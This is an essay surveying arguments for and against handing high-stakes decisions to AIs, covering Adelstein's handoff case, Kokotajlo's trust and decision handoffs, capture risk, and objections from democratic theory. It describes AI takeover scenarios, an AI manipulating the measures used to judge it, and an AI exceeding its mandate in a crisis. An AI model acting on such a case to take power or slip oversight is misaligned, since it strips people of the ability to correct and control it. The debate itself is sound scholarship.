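### Adelstein's argument for handing off

Adelstein wrote the fullest recent defence of AI rule, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), under his blogging pseudonym. He was then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, which published the essay as a personal guest post. He uses "handoff" to mean the transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AIs.

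He argues first that an AI could be more virtuous than humans. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim for honesty and compassion in an AI, and he sees no obvious limit to how far they could go. Second, a world with superintelligence will face problems that humans may not be intelligent enough to solve, such as dividing up resources in space without a wasteful contest, or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilisations. Third, some threats may require a faster decision than any human can make.

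He also thinks the moral stakes are enormous. He argues that every past society committed serious wrongs it considered normal, so ours probably does too. He guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one, and that a future nobody steered by moral values would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value. He expects the last of these if humans stay in charge, which is why he thinks good advice from AIs is not enough. He expects people to ignore unwelcome advice from an AI, just as people who become convinced that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

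Adelstein would not hand power to today's systems. He sets six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from how they behave when they could get away with misbehaving or from research into their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: they care about finding moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds when they meet new evidence.
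- No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values, and don't try to make their present ones permanent.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions they receive, and immensely superior to humans before they receive most of them.
- Testing: they have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and humans have spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

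His AIs would also have a different task from Yudkowsky's. They would follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise act on a compromise between the views people would reach on reflection. If half of humanity ended up with one theory, 30 percent with another and 20 percent with a third, the AIs would decide as a parliament with those proportions would. Forethought reports in a podcast summary that Adelstein leans towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge.

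### Who would lose their vote

Adelstein knows that this sounds like a benevolent dictatorship. He replies that AIs with better moral judgment would notice if taking decisions away from humans was wrong, and would leave resources widely distributed. He also suggests a compromise in which humans could keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe, which most people care much less about.

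Adelstein puts more weight on digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. If such minds are possible, he expects them eventually to outnumber humans enormously, citing Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion for each human. He argues that if digital minds received ordinary political rights, they would become the majority and make nearly all decisions, without a coup or any break with liberal principles. Humans could then stay in charge only by disenfranchising nearly everybody else.

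This argument can conflict with the one about superior judgment, which supports rule by the wisest AIs. Equal political rights would give every digital mind a vote, however foolish, and whoever manufactured the minds would be choosing the electorate. A reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful people would mass-produce digital minds to vote in their interests. Nine billion copies of a single model, all made by one company, could outvote eight billion humans. Adelstein replied that he supports only handoffs to virtuous AIs, but a right to vote that depends on virtue is not the equal right he appealed to.

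His last reply is that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. Societies already deny children the vote, and adults elect representatives to decide for them. Nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments researchers develop. And if AI rule would benefit billions of digital beings for every human who lost a vote, he thinks the benefits would outweigh the loss.

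Voters can dismiss their representatives, though, and children grow up and get the vote. Adelstein's AIs would resemble elected representatives only if humans could still remove them. His calculation also relies on beings that may never exist, and on the assumption that AIs would protect them and humans would not. If humans passed laws to protect digital minds, much of the benefit would not require handing power to AIs. Adelstein doesn't try to settle whether making better decisions could give anyone a right to rule, which Dahl and Estlund, among others, have debated at length.

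### Trusting AIs and letting them decide

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a trust-handoff, people put AIs in a position to take over if they chose to, and rely on them not to. In a decision-handoff, AIs in practice decide where society goes, even if a human still signs off on each decision. Kokotajlo compares a decision-handoff to a child king who leaves the running of the kingdom to a vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

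Kokotajlo illustrates both with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he helped write. In September 2027, a company lets a system that is superhuman at coding and hacking help run its own security and design its successor. Humans still give the orders, but the system could already be on a path to taking over. In another branch, by July 2028, obedient superintelligences negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart. The human committee in charge approves it without objection, because the AIs patiently persuaded it to drop every past objection.

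An AI can deserve trust without deserving to make the decisions. A nonprofit's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie or resist being fired, but still reject them because they would take the organisation in the wrong direction. An honest, obedient AI could likewise be a bad ruler. Kokotajlo predicts that powerful people will hand over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop who mostly gets in the way. If he is right about trust, AIs could have the power to take over well before anyone checks Adelstein's six conditions.

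Critics replied that the distinction is unclear. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed over trust. This critic suggested asking how much oversight and how many checks remain. Another asked about a president who makes every decision personally but relies on an AI's briefings. Kokotajlo accepts that both kinds come in degrees. The briefings may be the most worrying case for a democracy, because elections would continue and no one would have proposed a transfer of power.

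### Whether humans could take power back

Adelstein thinks the worry about irreversibility applies equally to human rule, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't think it's obvious that keeping power in human hands, with the option of giving it to AIs later, is safer than giving it to AIs who may later return it. But people who stay in charge can still choose a handoff next year, while people who have given up control of the courts, armies and computers depend on the AIs to give it back. For an early handoff, he would want a legal procedure for humans to retake control, similar to a constitutional convention. On the podcast, he and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought also discussed the opposite policy of "tying ourselves to the mast", which would make the handoff impossible for humans to reverse.

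*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) gives reasons why AIs might return power of their own accord:

- They conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, for instance because it lacked broad consent.
- They have achieved a limited set of goals, such as ending the immediate danger and preventing coups.
- They can't go further without becoming more capable, and can't make sure that they would stay trustworthy if they did.
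- They discover that they are misaligned but are honest enough to step down.

The post therefore recommends keeping human institutions in place. But in every case the AIs decide whether to return power. A constitutional convention would change this only if humans could enforce its decision.

Keeping the institutions may not be enough either. A commenter on the post argued that people who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to produce their own, and that nobody notices because their reviews still sound competent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary workplaces, where people learn to supervise a task by doing it, but AI systems now do it instead. After decades of good AI government, few humans might know how to run a power grid or negotiate a treaty. People would then still have the legal authority to end the arrangement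 but not the ability, and Rost's condition requires both.

One remedy is for people to practise working without AI. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* proposes testing whether staff can run essential operations safely without AI tools, just as pilots must be able to fly by hand when the automation fails. Another remedy is to monitor the loss as it happens. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes a mathematical model of the groups whose agreement settles a decision. By counting the humans and AIs in these groups over time, researchers could track humans' loss of collective control before it became irreversible. People would still have to act on those measurements while they could.

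### How anyone could verify superior moral judgment

A chess program's strength can be measured by how often it wins, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI's ethical judgments are right. The AI would be most useful where it disagreed with people. Yet if it recommended something that almost everyone found repugnant, they could not tell from the recommendation whether it had discovered a moral truth or made a terrible mistake.

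Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have become better at philosophy than the best humans, and building benchmarks to test this. Philosophers can often spot a bad argument without knowing the right conclusion, so these tests could reveal an AI that contradicts itself or misses an obvious objection. But philosophers disagree about the questions he wants AIs to settle, such as whether adding more happy people makes the world better. Running a company well would show that an AI was competent, and perhaps honest, but wouldn't test its views on population ethics.

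Forethought's podcast covered two further ideas. One is to use AIs to design the tests for other AIs, though Moorhouse doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. The other is to train AIs with different rules for forming beliefs and see whether they reach the same moral conclusions. Agreement would be better evidence than a single model's opinion, unless the models shared biases from similar training data.

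Yudkowsky's design has the same problem with its Last Judge. He says something about the future is guaranteed to horrify people today, just as America in 2000 would have horrified people in 1800. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who look at the output of their own extrapolation and are appalled that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. They may reject a good future because it is unfamiliar, but if they don't look, a bug may destroy the world. A judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong, but the judge would have almost no other evidence.

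The case for AI advice is therefore stronger than the case for AI rule. An adviser can persuade people one decision at a time, and people can stop listening if the results are bad. Adelstein would answer that people would reject the best advice. That may be true, but it doesn't justify overruling them unless there is some way to know that the advice was right.

### What happens if someone captures the system

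An AI guardian could be wise when it took office and still fall under someone's control later. A reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter pointed out that companies and states can rewrite an AI's whole character, which nobody can yet do to a human. In an ordinary state, a would-be dictator has to win over or intimidate judges, generals, officials and journalists. If one AI did all their jobs, a single intrusion would be enough to take control. Adelstein replied that an AI controlled by a corporation or a state presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so his conditions would rule it out. But those conditions apply before the handoff, and someone could alter the AI afterwards.

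The cumulative risk of capture grows the longer a guardian rules. If the chance of capture were 0.1 percent a year, the total risk would be about 18 percent over the 200 years of Goertzel's guardian and about 86 percent over 2,000 years. A permanent guardian would be safe only if the yearly risk kept falling quickly towards zero.

Adelstein proposes two main defences. An international project could build the AIs that will hold power, while strict rules like those on nuclear weapons kept private rivals out. Or governments could require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before it went ahead, while human and AI investigators checked for collusion. The second defence is more promising against a single corrupt developer, because a conspirator would have to control every model. It would protect less against the governments themselves, which would choose the models and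 the investigators. Goertzel was asked why an AI guardian's developers wouldn't secretly program it to obey only them. He answered that anyone who suspected them of this might capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk.

The protections against capture also conflict with the protections against error. If humans can correct a guardian whose values turn out to be wrong, whoever gains control of the correction mechanism can use it to seize power. Making the guardian impossible to alter would prevent this, but it would also prevent humans from correcting the guardian's values. Constitutions manage a similar conflict by making amendments possible but difficult, and by dividing the power to make them. A guardian could have a comparable arrangement, with the keys needed to change it held by many independent institutions.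 Those institutions would have to stay competent and outside the guardian's control, so humans would have to keep much of the power that the handoff was supposed to transfer.

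## Whether better judgment gives a right to rule

Many doubts about AI rule are practical. The AI might be less wise than its builders think, or somebody might capture it. Suppose instead that the AI judges moral and political questions better than any person or parliament, and that nobody can bribe, threaten or reprogram it. Democratic theorists have long argued that a ruler needs more than good judgment to have a right to rule. But most of them were thinking of human rulers, and some of their arguments rely on faults that this AI would not have.

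Suppose an AI ruler concludes that raising animals for meat is a grave wrong and orders all livestock farms to close. Suppose also that it is right, though most people disagree. A farmer asks why she has to obey.

### Dahl on who is qualified to govern

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, finds three claims in Dahl's case against guardianship: the people know as much about moral truth as any elite does, no elite would act on that truth unless it were under the people's control, and only the people can say who belongs to the elite.

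The claim about moral knowledge applies well to nuclear weapons, Dahl's own subject. An expert on missiles can estimate how many would survive a surprise attack, but this training gives no special insight into whether a country may threaten to burn cities. Nobody has found a group of humans who are reliably better than others at answering such moral questions. An AI that was better would defeat this argument, and Rost accepts that a superintelligence might have the knowledge Dahl thought no human could have.

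The claim about control is also much weaker when the ruler is an incorruptible AI. Voters need to be able to dismiss human rulers because humans enrich themselves and protect their friends. An incorruptible AI would not need elections to keep it honest, although elections also tell rulers what people's lives are like. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* defends a modest version of this point, that people ought to take part in deliberation about their own interests even if they are not the best judges of them. But an AI could interview every farmer in the world before it closed the farms, and the farmers would still have no power over the decision.

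The problem of selection is harder to remove. Several companies would have models, and each might present its own as the wisest. Even if a wise AI existed, people would still need a way to identify it. If its makers choose, they hold the decisive power at that moment. If voters choose, the most important decision depends on their judgment, although the reason for having a guardian was that they judge badly. Shaveko rejects all three of Dahl's claims, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. That could be true even if nobody could reliably identify those people.

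Dahl (1989) also argued in *Democracy and its critics* that people learn to act as morally responsible beings partly by governing themselves, and that guardians would take this away from them however well they ruled.

### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor, for example, may know that a patient should stop smoking, but this doesn't entitle the doctor to search the patient's house for cigarettes. A would-be ruler needs a further principle to show that better knowledge justifies power.

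Estlund holds that coercive political power needs a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes views that are crazy or vicious, but includes many that are merely mistaken. So even if the AI is right about animals, to answer the farmer it would have to show that people with a wide range of reasonable outlooks could accept it as the decision-maker.

Part of Estlund's case against human experts relies on their failings. Educated people may share biases from their class, race or sex, and these could cancel out the advantage of knowing more. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* discusses this "demographic objection". The objection gives no reason to reject an AI without such biases. A real AI trained on human writing might well have them, but then it would not be as wise as the example assumes.

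Reasonable disagreement is a more lasting obstacle. A Catholic bishop, a Muslim scholar and a utilitarian philosopher would each name different moral experts. Each would also judge an AI's ethical conclusions by their own values, so they would struggle to agree that it was wiser than they were. But if every reasonable person eventually came to trust the AI's moral judgment as they now trust a calculator's arithmetic, Estlund's requirement might no longer rule out giving it authority.

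Mulligan replies that Estlund's test is too strict, because it would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. Reasonable people object to majority rule too. Estlund can answer that democracy needs less justification than rule by experts, because an equal vote doesn't rank some people above others. A supporter of AI rule would then ask why equality should be the default if it leads to much worse decisions.

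Unlike Estlund, who holds that truth alone is never enough to justify authority, Steingrüber and Baum argue that certainty about what is right could itself justify authority or coercion, because the demands would not be arbitrary. Since people lack that certainty, democratic procedures try to provide a political justification in place of a theoretical one. On this view, an AI that could prove its moral conclusions to everyone would reduce the need for democratic procedures.

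Each view fits some cases better than others. A passer-by may stop a man from beating a child without holding any office, and if livestock farming is as bad as the AI believes, stopping it may be similar. But most government decisions concern matters like tax rates, pensions and where to build a railway. These questions have several acceptable answers, and people have no duty to follow any particular one until somebody chooses it. They therefore need to know whose choice counts, and knowing the best railway route doesn't give anyone the right to choose it.

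Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, which Rost also discusses, is more favourable to the AI. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act better on reasons they already have. For this reason, a captain who doesn't know a harbour should follow the pilot. The captain doesn't need to understand the pilot's reasoning, but does need some way to know that the pilot's ships usually arrive.

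### Christiano on equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people must be treated as equals in a way they can see. People see the world from their own position and tend to confuse their own interests with the common good, so even a ruling class that sincerely tried to be fair would probably favour people like itself. Everyone else would have reason to suspect this bias. An equal vote gives each person public evidence of their equal standing.

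An AI with no interests of its own would not favour its own class, and if nobody controlled it, it would not create a human ruling class either. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman tests several defences of democracy against an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. He thinks people who value democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to hand over power if the algocrat did better. Those who value democracy as a relationship between equals may have no good objection either, because the algocrat would not live among people as a privileged superior, and farmers and bankers would equally lack political power.

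But the requirement that equality be visible still applies. The farmer can check whether she has a vote, but she could not check the AI's claim that it had given her interests the same weight as everyone else's, even if it were true, because the calculation would cover billions of people and animals.

*Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* describes a similar dilemma for politicians whose moral advisers use arguments too complex to follow. If the politicians ignore the advice, they are more likely to make the wrong decision. If they defer to it, they give some citizens more influence than others. The paper proposes basing policy only on reasons that all citizens can understand. This would prevent a superintelligent ruler from using the insights that made it worth having, unless it could find simple arguments for them, like the best arguments against slavery. But if the AI could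 explain its case against livestock farming that simply, it could try to persuade the voters and let them decide to close the farms.

Lechterman finds the idea of self-determination more promising. People who live under laws they had no part in making may feel alienated from the society those laws create, even if the laws serve them well. He doesn't know how much weight self-determination deserves, and expects many people would give it up for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

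| Argument against rule by the wise | What it relies on | Does it apply to a wise, incorruptible AI? |
|---|---|---|
| No elite knows more about moral truth than the people (Dahl) | Limits of human knowledge | No |
| Rulers abuse power that nobody controls (Dahl) | Human self-interest | No |
| Only the people can say who is qualified (Dahl) | Rival candidates and no agreed test | Yes, until people have a test they trust |
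| Knowledgeable people may share hidden biases (Estlund) | Human social background | No |
| Power needs a justification that all qualified views could accept (Estlund) | Reasonable disagreement | Yes, while reasonable people disagree about the AI |
| People must be able to see that they count equally (Christiano) | Limits on what citizens can check | Yes, and more than to human rulers |
| People become responsible by governing themselves (Dahl) | The effect on citizens | Yes |

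### Donahue on what a people achieves

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, also concludes that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, alone or together. He takes this as a sign that those objections miss what is fundamentally wrong with epistocracy. He objects instead that no form of epistocracy gives a people an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.

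"A people" here means a community acting together. Under a wise AI ruler, individuals could still be brave, generous and honest. But they could not act together as the British public did when it campaigned for decades for Parliament to abolish slavery in the empire. An AI might have issued the same law much sooner. The British would then have had a just law without having recognized as a nation that slavery was wrong or acted to end it.

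The same example shows how much harm acting on the objection can cause. About 800,000 people were still enslaved when Parliament passed its abolition act in 1833. It would have been outrageous to tell them to wait so that the British could reach the right conclusion by themselves. The people harmed by a society's slow moral progress are often not the ones who get credit for it. If AI rule would save a million lives a year, preserving the chance for collective achievement seems far too weak a reason to refuse it. It is also no reason to accept extinction, which would end that chance.

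The objection is stronger when the gains from AI rule are small or when humans could get most of them another way. It also gives a reason to limit what an AI decides. People can have an adequate opportunity for achievement without making every decision, so they could leave disease control to an AI and still decide for themselves how to treat animals, criminals or foreigners. A permanent and general handoff would reduce that opportunity the most, and Adelstein's case for handoff concerns exactly these large moral questions. A supporter might say that giving power to a wiser ruler would be a great moral achievement. Even if it were, it might be the last one, and later generations would have had no part in it.

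### Ruling people who cannot check the ruler

Rost considers what happens when the difference in ability is so large that people can no longer judge how well they are governed. The arrangement he tests is much milder than Adelstein's. An AI has one defined task, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. A constitution limits its powers, national and local governments keep all their others, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role and must periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job. He then applies six conditions, each of which he treats as necessary:

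- Legitimacy: the arrangement has a defensible claim to authority, for example because citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions.
- Accountability: the AI's actions are open to view, it answers to some body for them, and that body can impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: human institutions can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: citizens can effectively contest what it does.
- Subsidiarity: it handles only what lower levels of government can't.
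- Resilience: the rest of the system keeps working if it fails.

Even this limited AI fails four of them (legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience) for reasons that better engineering would not remove. Rost thinks new institutions might fix the problems with subsidiarity and resilience. Courts could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AIs could check one another so that no single failure was fatal. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds.

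His argument about legitimacy depends on the difference between decisions people can't inspect and decisions they couldn't understand even if they could inspect them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. The program was hard to inspect because its developer treated it as a trade secret, and disclosure could have solved that. Citizens might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if it disclosed everything.

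The checks on a central bank can back one another up. The bank publishes its minutes, its governor testifies before the legislature, and politicians can replace the governor. If the minutes are obscure, the legislature can still see whether inflation is on target. With a superintelligence, all of these checks would depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so they would tend to fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 20 percent of serious errors. If they work independently, only 0.8 percent of errors get past all three, compared with 20 percent if they always fail together.

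Rost considers Raz's service conception the most promising route to legitimacy, because it requires only a track record. But a superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. If they judged it by public satisfaction, for instance, it could raise satisfaction by changing what people wanted. The AI might then be the only one able to tell whether the measures were still any good. This worry is weaker for results that are hard to mistake, such as famine or war, and Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results.

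Some of Rost's argument is true by definition, because he calls the gap in ability "radical" at the point where overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work. His framework also gives no way to recognise that point in practice. He answers the charge of circularity by applying the same six conditions to existing institutions, with mixed results, but concedes that these institutions don't fully meet all of them. A supporter of AI rule could reply that an arrangement which fails several conditions might still be better than current governments.

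### Who decides whether to build it

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue that democracies should ask whether they want AGI at all before asking how to keep it safe. A few people at a very small number of companies are now making that choice. Public debate has been about rules to reduce AGI's harms, and people have taken its arrival for granted. Lazar and Pascal want democracies to decide explicitly whether to go ahead, and they cite human cloning as proof that societies can stop a technology. The comparison is encouraging but limited, since companies and armies had much less to gain from cloning than they do from AGI.

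They also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company may ask thousands of citizens how its model should behave, but the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Steingrüber and Baum similarly point out that training a model on human ratings or written principles can give it values supplied by either experts or the public. Lazar and Pascal expect investors to win when the public interest conflicts with profits, for example over which data to train on. They want deep public oversight and a well-funded public alternative to the companies' research.

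Lazar and Pascal argue that even a perfectly aligned AGI could end democracy without any seizure of power. If it is better than most people at cognitive tasks, it will probably be better at governing too. Clubs, schools, workplaces and government agencies would adopt it first. Once people had let it carry out their decisions, they would be tempted to let it choose which problems to work on, and then to let it set society's priorities. Controls would be of little use, because decades of work on automation show that people who are supposed to step in at critical moments often fail to. Lazar and Pascal don't think using some AGIs to control others would be adequate either, because institutions run by people would have to be able to exercise control, and people would have to expect them to.

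Rost describes three ways an AI's mandate could grow like this. Legislatures that see it doing well could lawfully give it one new area after another. Each step would have democratic approval, but no voter would have considered the combined expansion. In a crisis, the AI might go beyond its powers, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. And since problems such as trade, migration and climate overlap, an AI with authority over one would always have some reason to deal with the others.

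Calls for "democratic" AI can be vague, however, and Masley argues in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that some are authoritarian. He contrasts two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed and stops them from forcing one way of life on everyone. Homogenizing democracy tries to discover the good values the majority supposedly holds and imposes them on the rest. For example, if a town that is 80 percent Catholic can vote on everything anyone builds there, its Muslims may never get a mosque. Masley thinks people also overlook a minority when they say nobody wants AI, since about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily.

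Masley also objects to making each model reflect majority opinion. A chatbot with the views of the median American would be unsure about evolution, and he is glad that today's chatbots are not. He would prefer communities with different outlooks to have their own models. To show how hard it is to share power with people one disagrees with, he quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes Google's outside ethics board. Google spent two years preparing the board, which had nine members and no power to block anything. After Google appointed a conservative whose views on gay and transgender people offended many, a campaign began and the board fell apart within about a week.

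One of Masley's readers replied that ordinary voters don't accept his pluralism, and would see nothing undemocratic in banning fast food or Apple. That is true of many voters, but it doesn't follow that a majority has a right to ban whatever it dislikes.

Masley's argument gives little support to AI rule. He says the public has a right to intervene when AI could concentrate power or impose serious risks, including existential ones, that citizens never agreed to. His defence of unrepresentative chatbots also depends on people being able to use a different one. He has no interest in the Taliban's opinions about today's models, but says he would return to the question if AI came to run all of society. If a single AI governed the world, nobody could choose a different ruler, so its values would be a matter for everyone.

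### Whether voters could consent to irrevocable rule

Suppose a company or government held a worldwide referendum on a permanent handoff. An irreversible decision can still be democratic, as when people vote to flood a valley to make a reservoir. A permanent handoff is different because it takes away the means by which people would make all their later decisions. Dahl distinguished delegation, which the people can take back, from giving up final control. A country can delegate a great deal to experts and remain a democracy, as long as it keeps the power to reclaim what it delegated.

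Mill thought that an individual could not validly sell himself into slavery, because we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice would destroy it. In a referendum on installing a permanent ruler, voters would also be giving away other people's freedom. If 60 percent of six billion adults voted yes, 2.4 billion would get a ruler they had rejected. Children and everyone born later would have had no say.

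Ordinary elections also leave the losers with governments they voted against. Estlund doubts that making an arrangement democratic is enough to spare people from being ruled by others against their will. If he is right, a handoff isn't illegitimate just because some people opposed it. But the losers of an ordinary election can campaign to reverse the result, which the losers of this referendum could not do.

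*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* connects the loss of conditional authority to self-respect. Part of people's self-respect comes from believing that their demands count because they are the ones making them. Citizens who deferred blindly to a superintelligence would lose this. The paper also holds that recognising someone's superior judgment already presupposes a kind of equality. Voters who declared an AI wiser than themselves would be using their own judgment, and if the vote were irrevocable, they could never use that judgment to change the decision. The paper accepts using AI to summarise what a public thinks, so that the public can understand itself better, but not making the summary binding.

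A supporter of permanent AI rule has two good replies. First, every generation binds later ones through constitutions, debts and borders, and nobody consents to the state they are born in. Second, if human rule ended in extinction, that would also be irrevocable, and future people would have no say in it either. If the only alternatives were permanent AI rule and extinction, most people would presumably want the AI to rule, and a vote for it might make the takeover permissible. But it is much harder to see how that vote could give people born a century later a duty to obey the AI.

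A mandate that lapses unless voters renew it would avoid much of this, and Rost's limited arrangement includes such a rule. Renewal would be more than a formality only if people could still govern themselves after voting no and the AI did not shape the campaign.

### What people say about government by AI

Opinion surveys can show whether a referendum on AI government would have any chance of passing, though they can't settle whether anyone has a right to rule. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, in which researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving the seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. The idea was supported by 51 percent of Europeans, more than 75 percent of Chinese respondents, 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons.

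The survey averaged about 250 people per country, so sampling error alone could move a typical national figure by around six percentage points. That matters for a figure close to 50 percent, but it can't explain the difference between China and Britain. The survey also took place more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so few respondents had used an AI that could hold a useful conversation. Their answers may reflect their views of politicians as much as their views of AI.

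The question also concerned a much smaller change than a handoff, since the AIs would have sat beside human legislators, who could presumably have voted to remove them. Respondents may have imagined quite different systems. Lechterman describes Alisa, a chatbot put forward as a challenger to Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo to give every citizen a personal bot that would negotiate laws with everyone else's. Hidalgo's bots would try to follow what each citizen wants, whereas Lechterman's algocrat could overrule all citizens. Someone could support the bots, or a few AI seats in parliament, and still vote against giving an AI permanent final authority.

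## Whether a small group of experts can judge for humanity

Before an AI could rule anyone, people would have to decide whether to build it and what to let it do. Most plans for a decisive actor leave those decisions to very few people. Estlund would say that their expertise gives them no authority over everyone else. Critics who call the plans technocratic usually also expect the group to judge badly, because it poorly understands what other people value and its members share unquestioned assumptions.

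The laboratory's decision combines a technical forecast about the rival's system with a moral judgment about how many deaths to risk. Outsiders who see only the decision can't tell how much each contributed.

### Whose idea of catastrophe

Two researchers in the field, Zoe Cremer, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this charge in *Democratising Risk* (2021). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their criticism starts from the second half of that definition, since people have to decide what humanity's prospects are before they can say what would count as losing them.

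In a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace the field's usual answer to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism: there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human, for example as enhanced or digital beings with much longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism: the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, whoever has it and whenever they live.
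- Strong longtermism: in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

On this view, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would not put the two in the same category.

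Two laboratories with identical forecasts about AI could make opposite choices because they disagree about how much future people count. Suppose an intervention would kill one billion of the eight billion people alive today and lower the risk of extinction for the rest. If only people alive today count, it has to lower that risk by about 14 percentage points to save as many people as it kills (one billion divided by the remaining seven billion). Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves Earth. If all of those people count equally, a reduction of one in ten million is enough.

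Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This survey doesn't show how many people outside the association would agree with it, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows. Their evidence about institutions is better. Most people in the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, a few very rich donors paid for much of the work, and the field's ideas had already reached the British government and a report by the UN Secretary-General.

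Much of this criticism doesn't affect the basic argument for a pivotal act. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and a laboratory trying to save eight billion living people needn't be transhumanist or longtermist. The criticism applies more strongly to what comes after the act. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that humanity first reduce existential risk to a minimum and only then begin a "Long Reflection" about its future, which is close to what Soares wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't know they have reached safety until they have decided which futures are bad enough to guard against. A transhumanist, for instance, would see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else might see it as a protection. Soares's group would have to take sides on such questions while it was still stabilising the world.

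Cremer and Kemp propose four reforms. Researchers should study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They should state the moral and factual assumptions in their risk estimates. They should adopt methods from fields such as climate science, which examine how a society's weaknesses and its own responses add to a danger. Finally, the field should recruit people who think differently and submit its policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider public for approval. Cremer and Kemp want public approval partly as a safeguard, because they think it vanishingly unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people to slightly improve the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

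### Unpopular views and absent voters

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may still be right, writing that representativeness shows nothing about whether a belief is true. The first people to call for the abolition of slavery were also unrepresentative, but they had to persuade a parliament, whereas a decisive actor could impose its view without persuading anyone. The possibility that a minority is right is a good reason to fund and publish its work, but a much weaker reason to let it act alone, unless there is no time to persuade anyone.

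Effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, debated the paper in the comments on Cremer's forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. One commenter complained that the paper never mentioned the difficulty of including future generations in a democracy. This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts the estimate of 10^16 future people, because people alive today would then be less than a millionth of those affected. An assembly of living citizens, like the laboratory, would be a tiny minority deciding for everyone else.

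Experts don't represent future people either, though. Unborn people can't correct a group that claims to speak for them but misjudges their interests. Many living voters at least have children, and voters would themselves suffer from many of the same disasters. The objection shows that present-day democracy leaves out future people, but it doesn't show that anyone else would represent them better.

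One commenter replied that direct democracy is a very bad way to run anything that has to get things done. Cremer and Kemp's proposal is looser, since they regard democracy as a matter of degree. Another commenter attacked their remark that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent. This commenter did find it abhorrent, because almost half of all children would die. A third answered that Cremer and Kemp's point was that some moral codes would tolerate such a future and others would not.

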